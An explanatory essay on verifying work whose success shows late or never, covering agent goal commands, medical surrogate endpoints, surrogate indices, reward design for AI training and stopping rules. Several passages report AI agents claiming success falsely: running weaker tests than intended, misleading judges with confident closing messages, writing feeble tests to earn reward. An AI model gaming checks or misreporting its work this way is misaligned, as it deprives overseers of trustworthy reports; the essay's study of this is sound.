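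Liu notes that a certificate shows that the recorded evidence supports the answer, not that the answer is true. If somebody in Leeds entered 410 parcels when the real number was 401, the certificate for 45 would still pass. It would also pass if the manager had wanted returned parcels taken off but the contract didn't mention them, a common problem with written criteria. The software that records the receipts must also record them faithfully. The main comparison covers only 22 synthetic tasks with one model setup, and nobody has reported an independent reproduction.

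### Commands that keep an agent working

In 2026, coding agents gained commands that keep them working towards a condition the user states. Whenever the agent would otherwise stop, it starts another turn (a stretch of work that may include many tool calls), until a model decides that the condition holds. OpenAI added one such command, `/goal`, to its coding agent Codex on 30 April (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). Anthropic's Claude Code also has a `/goal` command, but the two products use different models to make that decision.

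When Claude Code is working toward a goal, a second model decides whether it has finished. After each turn, the software sends the goal's completion condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, by default one from Anthropic's Haiku line. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this model returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance. "Met" clears the goal. "Impossible" also clears it but records a failure, much like the failure condition that programmers give an achievement goal.

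The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it sees only the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose a condition that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as passing a named set of tests, and to state how Claude should prove it. The evaluator can then read the test results once Claude runs them. But if Claude runs a weaker test than the user had in mind, as the agents in *DeployBench* often did, the evaluator may see only a pass. The evaluator is a separate model from the one doing the work, but confident closing messages have misled judges of this kind. Users who want a firmer check can write a Stop hook, which can run their own script after every turn.

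In Codex, the working model marks its own goal as complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says the model must first compare the objective with evidence such as changed files, test results and benchmark output, and shouldn't finish just because it believes it is "probably done". Willison found that OpenAI had built the feature mainly from prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn, so the audit is an instruction to the model. The working model can inspect files and run tests, which Claude Code's evaluator can't, but it is judging its own work. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says Codex stops when it is "confident" it has reached the stopping condition, and suggests treating the run as a background task that needs no monitoring. The research on false success suggests that users should at least inspect the result.

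Both products have ways to end a run that isn't succeeding. When a Codex goal reaches its budget, the model should summarise its progress instead of claiming completion. In Claude Code, the user can write a limit into the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns", but the evaluator judges this limit from the conversation too, so it is less strict than one that software counts. Both products also treat turns without tool calls as a sign of trouble. Claude Code returns control to the user after several such turns in a row, with the goal still set, and Codex doesn't start the next turn automatically after even one.

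The two companies recommend these commands for similar work, nearly all of which has an endpoint. OpenAI warns against a goal like "Make this better" because it gives Codex no reliable way to tell when it has finished. When the result is uncertain, the condition can describe a report instead. In OpenAI's example, Codex tried to reproduce a finance paper whose original random seeds and training data were unavailable. An exact reproduction was impossible, so the goal asked for something Codex could finish, namely the best available attempt and a report that separated confirmed results from approximate and blocked ones.

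One of Anthropic's suggested conditions is to work through a backlog of reported problems until the queue is empty. This is an achievement goal, so Claude Code clears it as soon as the evaluator finds the queue empty. If a customer reports a new problem an hour later, the cleared goal won't prompt Claude to work on it. Anthropic offers a separate command for ongoing work, `/loop`, which repeats an instruction at set intervals until the user stops it or Claude decides that the work is done.

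## Success that shows late or never

Many tasks have to end before anyone can see whether they did any good. A queue of reported problems is different, because once an AI agent has worked through it, anyone can see that it is empty.

Some results come late. A company can test a heart drug for a year, but the drug's effect on how long patients live may take ten years to show, and results in basic research can take decades. Other results never show because they are things that didn't happen. A jeweller who hires a guard can't tell how many robberies the guard prevented, because a thief who saw the guard and walked on left no trace. Some results are visible, but their cause is unclear. A shop's sales may rise by 12% in the month after it launches a new website, but if a rival closed that month and Christmas was near, the website may not be the reason.

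Waiting helps only if the result will eventually appear. For the jeweller and the website, statisticians treat each shop as having two potential outcomes, one with the change and one without it. The effect of the change is the difference between them, but only one ever happens. Watching a single jeweller for longer won't reveal the other outcome, but comparing many jewellers can provide an estimate of the average effect. If an insurer pays for guards at 100 jewellers chosen at random from 200, the difference in robberies between the two groups estimates how many the guards prevented. The owner of the website can show the new version to a random half of visitors during the same month, so that Christmas and the rival's closure affect both halves alike.

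Someone has to arrange such a comparison before the work starts, and it supports a weaker claim than the client may want. The jeweller can say that guards prevent robberies on average in similar shops, but not that this guard prevented one. A country with a nuclear deterrent has no large group of similar countries to compare itself with, and the defenders of a single network that has had no breach have much the same problem.

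### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

When a result comes late rather than never, people usually look for a proxy that arrives early. In medicine this is a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which doctors measure in place of the outcome they care about, usually survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint, so a drug that doesn't affect survival shouldn't change a surrogate for it.

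Statisticians usually turn this rule into four conditions, known as the Prentice criteria:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the true endpoint.
- The surrogate and the true endpoint are related.
- Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient had adds nothing to the prediction of the true endpoint.

With *T* for the true endpoint, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment, the last condition is

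$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

One condition for a valid surrogate is that the whole effect of the treatment on survival passes through it. A strong correlation between the surrogate and survival isn't enough to meet this condition, because a drug can easily affect survival in ways the surrogate doesn't pick up.

Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that the criteria are hard to verify and that they match Prentice's own definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead. Testing the last condition directly requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the true endpoint for the same patients, which means running the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. The result helps only with later drugs that work in the same way as the one in the trial.

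### Drugs that improved the proxy and raised deaths

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and leave the survivor with extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that doctors wanted to suppress these beats because the heart contracts before it has filled, so it pumps too little blood, and because the beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. They reasoned that drugs that suppressed the beats should prevent sudden deaths.

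The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients first tried the drugs, and those whose extra heartbeats stopped or became much rarer were then randomly assigned to the drug that had worked or a placebo. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started and 1,727 had passed the first stage. If the task had been to suppress extra heartbeats, it would have ended there, with success in 75% of patients.

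The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients on them were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to the final counts in Journal Watch (1991). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

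All the patients being compared had responded well on the proxy, yet deaths were much more common among those given the drugs than among those given a placebo. The last Prentice condition had failed because the drugs were affecting survival in some way the proxy didn't measure, which the investigators couldn't identify. Without the placebo group, the harm might have stayed hidden, since people who have just had a heart attack often die, and a doctor who lost a patient on flecainide would have had little reason to blame the drug.

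Even when a trial counts deaths, people may conclude more from it than it settles. CAST enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a later review, argues that doctors then applied CAST's result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

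A single proxy can miss a good deal of what a treatment does, so economists have tried combining several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. The experimental data show who received a treatment and what happened to them early on, but not the long-run outcome. The observational data come from other people, and show early outcomes and the long-run outcome but not who was treated. The surrogate index is a prediction of the long-run outcome from the early ones, which the researchers learn from the observational data. They then apply it to everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction for treated people with the average for the rest:

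$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{i \in \text{treated}} \hat{Y}_i - \frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{i \in \text{control}} \hat{Y}_i$$

Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the predicted long-run outcome for person *i*, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the sizes of the two groups. Suppose a school cuts its class sizes, and reading scores rise by four points and maths scores by two. If older records show that the chance of finishing school is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra reading point and 0.25 higher for each extra maths point, the index predicts a gain of 2.5 percentage points. This prediction is available years before those pupils are old enough to finish.

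The prediction is right on average if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfoundedness.** Nothing that affects the outcomes also decided who got the treatment, after allowing for people's known characteristics. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy.** The whole effect of the treatment passes through the early outcomes, as in Prentice's last condition. Smaller classes might also make pupils more confident in ways that no test score records, and then the assumption fails.
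- **Comparability.** Early outcomes predict the long run in the same way in both sets of data.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job assistance programme whose long-term effect they already knew. In the late 1980s, a random draw assigned welfare recipients in Riverside, California, to the programme or a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the Riverside outcomes after the early quarters, built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places, and compared its estimates with a naive estimate that assumes the early effect lasts.

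| Quarters of early data used | Naive estimate | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| True nine-year effect | 6.4 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of a result that took nine years to observe. The naive estimate was nearly double the observed result because the programme's effect faded.

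This is impressive, but the test had an advantage that a new programme would lack. After one quarter the index was as wrong as the naive estimate would later be, and only a comparison with the true effect showed that six quarters were enough. For a new programme, the true effect is not yet known. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have worked before, so that later studies can borrow one.

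With six quarters of data, the surrogacy assumption passed their checks, but comparability failed because Riverside's people worked slightly less in the long run than the index predicted from their early records. If the shortfall is the same for everyone, it cancels out when the treated and control groups are compared, which may be why the estimate was still good. Without surrogacy, the same data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4, so even the direction of the effect depends on that assumption.

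*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a study of a business's customers, also supports the method. It reports that after the first month the index's estimates were indistinguishable from the effects on revenue over 18 months, whereas choosing whom to target by short-term revenue did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

Online platforms, which run thousands of short experiments a year, worry less about simple proxies. *Evaluating for the long term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought effects rarely change direction between the short and long run, and found it hard to improve on the short-run version of the metric they cared about. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. These findings don't really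 contradict the Riverside result, because the experts mostly judged a proxy by whether it led to the same decision. The naive estimate in Riverside would have passed that test, since it was too high but had the right sign.

There are important exceptions, though, where early results later reversed. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off the parts of its ranking system that demote clickbait and pages made to show adverts. After a month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, which is also the only way to find out whether a proxy works.

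### Judging the process and scoring a forecast

A client can check whether the worker did the job properly instead of predicting the result. Courts judge surgeons by whether they took reasonable care, because luck also affects whether a patient recovers. Reviewing the process is especially useful when the result will never be visible. For example, a warehouse owner checks a guard's rounds because the owner can't see the thefts the guard prevented.

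A process standard is only as good as the evidence that the process leads to the result. In 1988, if a doctor prescribed flecainide after a heart attack and confirmed on a monitor that the extra heartbeats had stopped, many colleagues reviewing the case would have approved.

A task can also close on a forecast. The worker delivers a probability, the client accepts it, and somebody scores it when the answer arrives. A common method is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the true probability is *q* expects a score of

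$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.8, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while claiming certainty gives 0.20, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

One forecast is weak evidence about a forecaster, because an event given an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five. If the forecaster makes a hundred such forecasts and about 80 of the events happen, the forecaster is well calibrated, while a count of 60 would be very hard to explain as bad luck. A forecast can be scored only if its question eventually has an answer. A trial can settle whether fewer patients die on a drug than on placebo within five years, but there is no way to find out whether a guard prevented a robbery.

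None of these substitutes lets a drug company claim, when the work ends, that its drug saves lives. The table lists the claim each one allows instead.

| The task closes on | What the company can claim | How the drug could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A surrogate endpoint | The drug improves the proxy | It kills patients by some other route |
| A surrogate index | Early results predict fewer deaths, under three assumptions | It works differently from anything in the older records |
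| A review of the process | The researchers followed accepted methods | The accepted methods rest on a mistake |
| A forecast | A forecaster with a known record gives it an 80% chance | This is one of the 20% |

### Training AI on outcomes or on steps

AI developers make a similar choice when they train a model by reinforcement learning, because the reward can depend on the final answer or on the steps towards it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes two kinds of reward model, which are models that score another model's work. An outcome-supervised reward model scores the final result, while a process-supervised one gives feedback on every step. In results from 2022 and 2023, models trained with process supervision did better, and process-supervised reward models were better at picking out correct solutions, especially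 from many candidates. Feedback on steps also makes it harder for a model to earn a reward by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning.

Later work is less one-sided. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which compares the two approaches in small models, warns that process feedback can make training less stable and lead to long or unnecessary chains of reasoning. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that maximizing process rewards produces the best final outcomes only if the best action always scores higher than any worse one. Giving a mark for every correct line of an exam answer breaks this condition, because a candidate who fills a page with true but irrelevant algebra can outscore one who solves the problem in four lines. Developers can avoid the problem by adding intermediate rewards that cancel out over a whole run, but only when they can also reward the outcome.

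Training on outcomes can also teach a model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for outcomes became better at evaluating the steps in mathematical solutions. Several model families improved, but the gains were steadier in one that was already good at checking its work step by step. The choice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding steps may therefore matter less than it first seemed when outcomes are plentiful. But if outcomes take years, developers can start only from someone's judgement of the steps.

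*MONA* (2025) makes deliberate use of that judgement. In ordinary reinforcement learning an action gets credit for every reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to set up a trick now that pays off ten steps later. Under MONA, the training reward for each action is

$$r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count. Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary training can reward it for writing feeble tests, because its code then passes more often. Under MONA the tests earn only the overseer's approval, so weak ones gain nothing unless the overseer is fooled. The agent can still exploit mistakes in the overseer's judgement of a single step, which the MONA researchers consider easier to deal with. The drawback is that the agent has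 no reason to learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see.

### Ease of checking and the pace of progress

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can verify the result. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. His example of a task that is hard to verify is devising a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to invent and years to test.

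*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by how far anyone can verify the answers. For tasks with a perfect checker, it gives the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right as about $1 - e^{-pk}$, where *p* is the chance that each attempt is right. A model that is right only 5% of the time therefore has about a 99% chance of producing at least one right answer in 100 attempts, and the checker will identify it. Without a checker, the developer can't tell which of the 100 answers are right.

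A checker doesn't help if using it takes as much knowledge as doing the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) contrasts Sudoku, where checking a grid is much easier than filling it in, with factual questions, where someone who can't recall the answer usually can't confirm it either. It builds on an earlier finding that models can improve themselves on Sudoku but not on recalling facts.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he observes that benchmarks without most of the five properties would be unlikely to become popular, so his evidence has the same bias towards easily checked work that Naam sees in time-horizon benchmarks. Wei argues for the law but doesn't measure it.

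*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) scores 17,951 tasks from a US database of occupations. An AI model rated each task on eight properties that make it suitable for reinforcement learning, including how easily someone can verify the result. Verification and the variety of situations in a task had the lowest average scores. Data entry clerks, proofreaders and payroll clerks ranked as most exposed. Musicians and chief executives ranked much lower than in older indices based on what language models can already do, while power plant operators ranked higher. The task of keeping a plant running safely never ends, but AI can be trained on it readily because instruments show at every moment whether the plant is within its limits, and the plant is easy to simulate.

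Rankings from two other AI models were similar, with correlations of about 0.97. But the scores are AI models' estimates of how feasible training would be, and nobody has yet compared them with how fast AI improved at each task.

### Training when the verdict is slow or disputed

In a self-improvement loop, an AI system keeps whichever version of itself scores higher, so every round depends on a checker. According to *Veritas* (2026), most tasks from real-world use have no checker and can't enter such a loop until someone writes one. If the checker is flawed, the system gets better at exploiting the flaw.

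One answer is to use a reward model trained on people's preferences. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with rule-based checking, using the same training method and number of prompts for both. The table shows some results, in percentages, for a small four-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
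|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths problems, answers checked by rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths problems, scored by reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversations, scored by reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The model that trained only on conversations, with no correct answers, improved at maths almost as much as the one whose maths answers a program checked. Exact checking still helped a little on the hardest competition problems. The similar gains count against a strong version of Wei's law, which says AI improves only at tasks developers can verify. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from the human preferences it was trained on.

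The conversation scores need more caution because another AI model assigned them. They show that training on one model's judgments of good answers produced answers that a different model rated well. They don't measure whether the advice turned out well for anyone, which would take much longer to find out.

Other researchers break a disputed judgement into parts. One way is to use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grading model marks one by one, such as whether a medical answer mentions the main risk. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports that rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer, and that in one study combining them with exact checks worked better than either alone. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) argues for recording separately whether an output is valid, whether it does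 the task and how well it is presented, because a single score doesn't show which of these went wrong. Rubrics make a disagreement easier to locate, but someone still has to choose the criteria.

Neither approach makes a slow result arrive sooner. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people can safely hand over a task they don't understand as long as they can afford to verify the result. It gives thalidomide as a warning, since chemists could make the drug before biologists could check its long-term side effects. A surrogate index could give training an early score for tasks with slow results. But training searches for anything that raises the score, while the index is based on records of people whom nobody was trying to steer towards a high score. A system rewarded for a patient's first six months might find treatments that improve only those months, and nobody could tell this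 from the older records.

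## Budgets and stopping rules for work without an endpoint

A parcel depot with 12 vans and 900 addresses could spend days looking for the shortest set of routes, but the vans have to leave at eight. Its planning program will stop before it finds the best routes, which does little harm if the ones it has by then are good. Much other work has to stop while more effort would still improve it, and computer scientists, economists and statisticians have worked out rules for deciding when to stop.

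### Algorithms that can stop early

An anytime algorithm gives better answers the longer it runs. According to *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996), a problem calls for one when computing the best answer is infeasible or not worth the expense.

The performance profile of an anytime algorithm, written $Q(t)$, is the quality of its answer after running for time $t$. The profile never falls, since a program can always keep the best answer it has found. The depot can estimate its program's profile by letting it run for days on a few old orders. It might find that the first set of routes is 160 km longer than the best one, and that each minute of computing halves the excess, to 80 km, then 40, then 20.

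A contract algorithm needs to know its run time in advance, while an interruptible algorithm, such as the route planner, can return its best answer so far whenever somebody stops it. A consultant with a four-week contract who plans three weeks of interviews and a week of writing works like a contract algorithm. The consultant has almost nothing to deliver on day ten, and may not be able to make much use of two extra weeks if the client allows them. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, note that interruptible algorithms are more convenient but contract algorithms are often easier to design.

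### Contracts of doubling length

Anyone can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with increasingly long time limits and returning the last finished answer when interrupted. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed in 1991 that each contract should be twice as long as the one before. The table shows the worst time to interrupt, just before a contract finishes.

| Contract length (minutes) | Finishes at minute | Longest contract finished just before that | Time elapsed ÷ that contract's length |
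|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The last column approaches 4 but never reaches it. To see why, let $k$ be the number of contracts that have finished. Together they took

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1$$

minutes, and the longest of them took $L = 2^{k-1}$. The next contract takes $2^k$ minutes, so it finishes at minute $2^{k+1} - 1$. If the interruption comes at time $t$, before or just as that contract finishes, then

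$$t \le 2^{k+1} - 1 < 2^{k+1} = 4L$$

and so $L$ is more than $t/4$. Whenever the interruption comes after the first minute, the user gets an answer at least as good as the contract algorithm would have given in a quarter of the time. In the worst case in the table's last row, 16 of the 31 minutes went into the unfinished contract, seven into answers that a longer contract had since replaced, and eight into the answer the user receives.

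Doubling is the best growth rate. If each contract is $a$ times as long as the last, the worst ratio approaches $a^2/(a-1)$, which is 4.5 for $a = 1.5$, 4 for $a = 2$ and 4.5 again for $a = 3$. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, showed that no other sequence on a single processor does better than 4. Bernstein and colleagues found that the best ratio for processors working in parallel is about 2.6 for two and 1.4 for ten.

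The factor of four measures lost time, and how much quality is lost with it depends on the profile. At the depot, a quarter of 16 minutes is enough to cut the excess to 10 km, but on a problem where nothing useful appears until the fortieth hour, a quarter of the time may produce nothing. The calculation also assumes that each contract starts afresh, so a worker who can reuse earlier results loses less.

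Bounded tasks can be useful even to a client who can't say when they will need an answer. A town council that might have to decide on a new bridge at any time can commission a one-month study, then a two-month study, then a four-month one. Each study has a definite end, and after the first month the council always has a finished report.

### When another step costs more than it adds

Someone who controls the stopping time should compare what the next step adds with what it costs. Suppose a program is planning a depot's routes, each kilometre driven costs 50 pence, and each minute of delay costs £6 in drivers' wages. If the first minute of computing saves £40, the second £20, the third £10 and the fourth £5, the program should stop after three minutes, because the fourth would cost more than it saves. The routes would then be 20 km longer than the best.

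This rule is safe when the gains keep shrinking. It fails when a gain takes several steps to appear. Half a bridge is worth nothing, and the first hour of work on a proof usually adds nothing anyone can use, so someone who considered only the next step would never start either.

Looking one step ahead does work in what *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) calls Pandora's problem. Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing an unknown reward. She pays a fee to open each box, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps only the best reward she has found.

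Consider a company that pays £20 for each draft of a new logo and will use only one. Each draft is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to £1,000, whatever the earlier drafts were worth. In units of £1,000, each draft is an independent draw from a uniform distribution on 0 to 1, at a cost of 0.02. If the best draft so far is worth $y$, the next one beats it with probability $1 - y$, and beats it by $(1-y)/2$ on average when it does. The expected gain from one more draft is therefore

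$$\int_y^1 (x - y)\,dx = \frac{(1-y)^2}{2}$$

With a draft worth £700 in hand, the expected gain is £45, so another £20 is well spent. With one worth £850 it is about £11, so the company should stop. The break-even value $z$, which Weitzman calls the reservation price, makes the gain equal to the fee:

$$\frac{(1-z)^2}{2} = 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad 1 - z = 0.2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = 0.8$$

The company should stop at the first draft worth more than £800. It only needs to look one draft ahead because the best draft it has never gets worse, so once another draft isn't worth its fee, it never will be.

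The table compares this threshold with some others.

| Stop at the first draft worth more than | Drafts needed on average | Average value after fees |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | 2 | £710 |
| £700 | 3.3 | £783 |
| £800 | 5 | £800 |
| £900 | 10 | £750 |
| £990 | 100 | −£1,005 |

Weitzman's rule also covers boxes that differ from one another. Pandora works out a reservation price for each box, opens the one with the highest price first, and stops once her best reward exceeds the price of every closed box. In one of his examples, a firm can develop two technologies but use only one. The first costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The firm should try the second one first, even though the first is worth more by the usual measures, because it can still develop the first if the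 second fails. The difference is small, with an expected value of 56.3 for this order and 55.9 for the reverse.

Weitzman admits that many of his assumptions are unrealistic. Pandora knows every distribution in advance, can't abandon a box halfway through opening it and has no deadline. The company above would more likely learn as it went, since four poor drafts in a row may mean that £20 doesn't buy good work. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices still give the best strategy for a large class of ways a searcher might learn.

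The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people seldom know enough to calculate a threshold. Instead, they set an aspiration level, accept the first option that reaches it, and raise the level if good options prove common or lower it if they prove rare. He called this satisficing, a word requirements engineers later adopted for softgoals. The logo figures suggest why it can work well. A company that guesses £700 instead of £800 loses only £17 on average, while one that holds out for near-perfection does very badly, so being willing to lower the level matters more than choosing it precisely.

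### Checking results as they arrive

Pandora sees exactly what each open box contains, but test results are noisy, so someone who stops at the first good result may be stopping at a lucky one.

An online shop might compare two versions of a page and stop as soon as the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large at most 5% of the time. If the two versions are equally good and the shop checks once, it has a 5% chance of wrongly announcing a winner. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that this chance rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of checks, the shop is certain to find a false winner eventually.

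Sequential testing lets a tester check the evidence after every result by setting a stricter standard in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known method during the Second World War. A firm might use it to decide whether an AI service completes 90% of its tasks or only 70%. After each task, the firm updates the ratio of the results' probability at a 90% success rate to their probability at a 70% rate. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or one third. For an error rate of about 5% in each direction, the firm accepts the service when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

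Twelve successes in a row are enough to accept the service, and three failures in a row are enough to reject it. If the service fails once, it needs 17 successes. The test can take a long time if the true success rate is between 70% and 90%, so testers usually cap the number of trials.

AI agents face the same problem when a test sometimes passes by luck. If a faulty program passes one time in five, an agent that keeps rerunning the test has a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. An instruction to stop when the tests pass should also specify how many runs count.

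### Estimating the faults nobody has found

Someone looking for faults in a program or errors in a book needs to know what another day of searching would find. They can estimate the remaining errors from the pattern of those already found.

During their wartime codebreaking, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed one method of estimating the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. For example, if testers have made a program crash 50 times and traced the crashes to 12 faults, four of which caused only one crash each, the estimate is 4/50, so about 8% of further crashes would come from a new fault. If each crash costs £60 to produce, the next new fault will cost about £750 to find. The firm should keep testing if an undiscovered fault would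 do more than £750 of damage, and otherwise release the program.

The method doesn't reveal how many faults remain. The missing 8% could be one fairly common fault or 80 very rare ones.

Capture-recapture estimates the number. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For faults, two reviewers search the same program separately. Here the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%, so the 15 faults on the second list are probably about 60% of all the faults:

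$$\hat{N} = \frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25$$

The reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different faults, which leaves about two. A third reviewer who also finds 60% would find 1.2 of them on average, and the firm can compare the fee with the damage that 1.2 faults would do. If only five faults had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, with half still to find.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Both assumptions usually fail in a way that makes the estimate too low, because both reviewers notice the obvious faults and their lists overlap a lot. If the program also contained 20 subtle faults that neither reviewer could have recognised, the estimate would still be 25.

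### Agents that know their budget

Most agent software already caps the number of steps in a run, but the cap may not be included in the model's input. Recent research tests whether agents do better when they are shown how much of their budget remains.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-research agents separate budgets for searches and for opening pages. On BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require many searches, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% correctly with a budget of ten each and 12.6% with 100 each. It used little of the larger budget, making about 14 searches and opening between one and two pages per question. The agent stopped when it concluded that it had an answer or was stuck, with no signal that budget remained.

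Liu and colleagues then added a note after each tool result listing how much of each budget the agent had used and how much remained. With the note and a budget of only ten, the agent answered 12.8% of questions correctly, at 6.8 cents a question instead of 9.9. At a budget of 100, the note improved accuracy in all nine combinations of model and benchmark they tried, but by only 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. The models date from 2025. Seeing the budget seems to help agents spend money more sensibly, but not to answer many more hard questions correctly.

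Other designs require more of the agent. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the agent a token budget and has it state, before each step, how many tokens it expects to use. The software then reports the actual number so the agent can correct its next estimate. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) models an agent that has a hard spending limit and chooses among tools with a price for each call, without being sure what a call will return.

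An agent that could predict its own costs could also stop when a task was hopeless. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by replaying recordings of complete runs turn by turn. At each turn, the model had to either give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible. In all four test environments, all five models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been spent.

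Even these late warnings were useful. Ending a run at the first verdict of "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant saved the most tokens but also gave up most often on runs that would have succeeded. These savings don't count the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every turn. Lin and colleagues also trained a small model to make better predictions. It quickly learned to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones, but its cost ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time.

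### Three hundred dollars for an open problem

Mathematics has exact success criteria, but a search for an answer may never end, so it shows what a budget can and can't do. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, and many are still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 of the most interesting ones, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected. An AI agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language for writing proofs. It had one attempt at each, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

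Epoch AI ran five models and published the results on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none, and every attempt that didn't produce a verified proof used up its budget.

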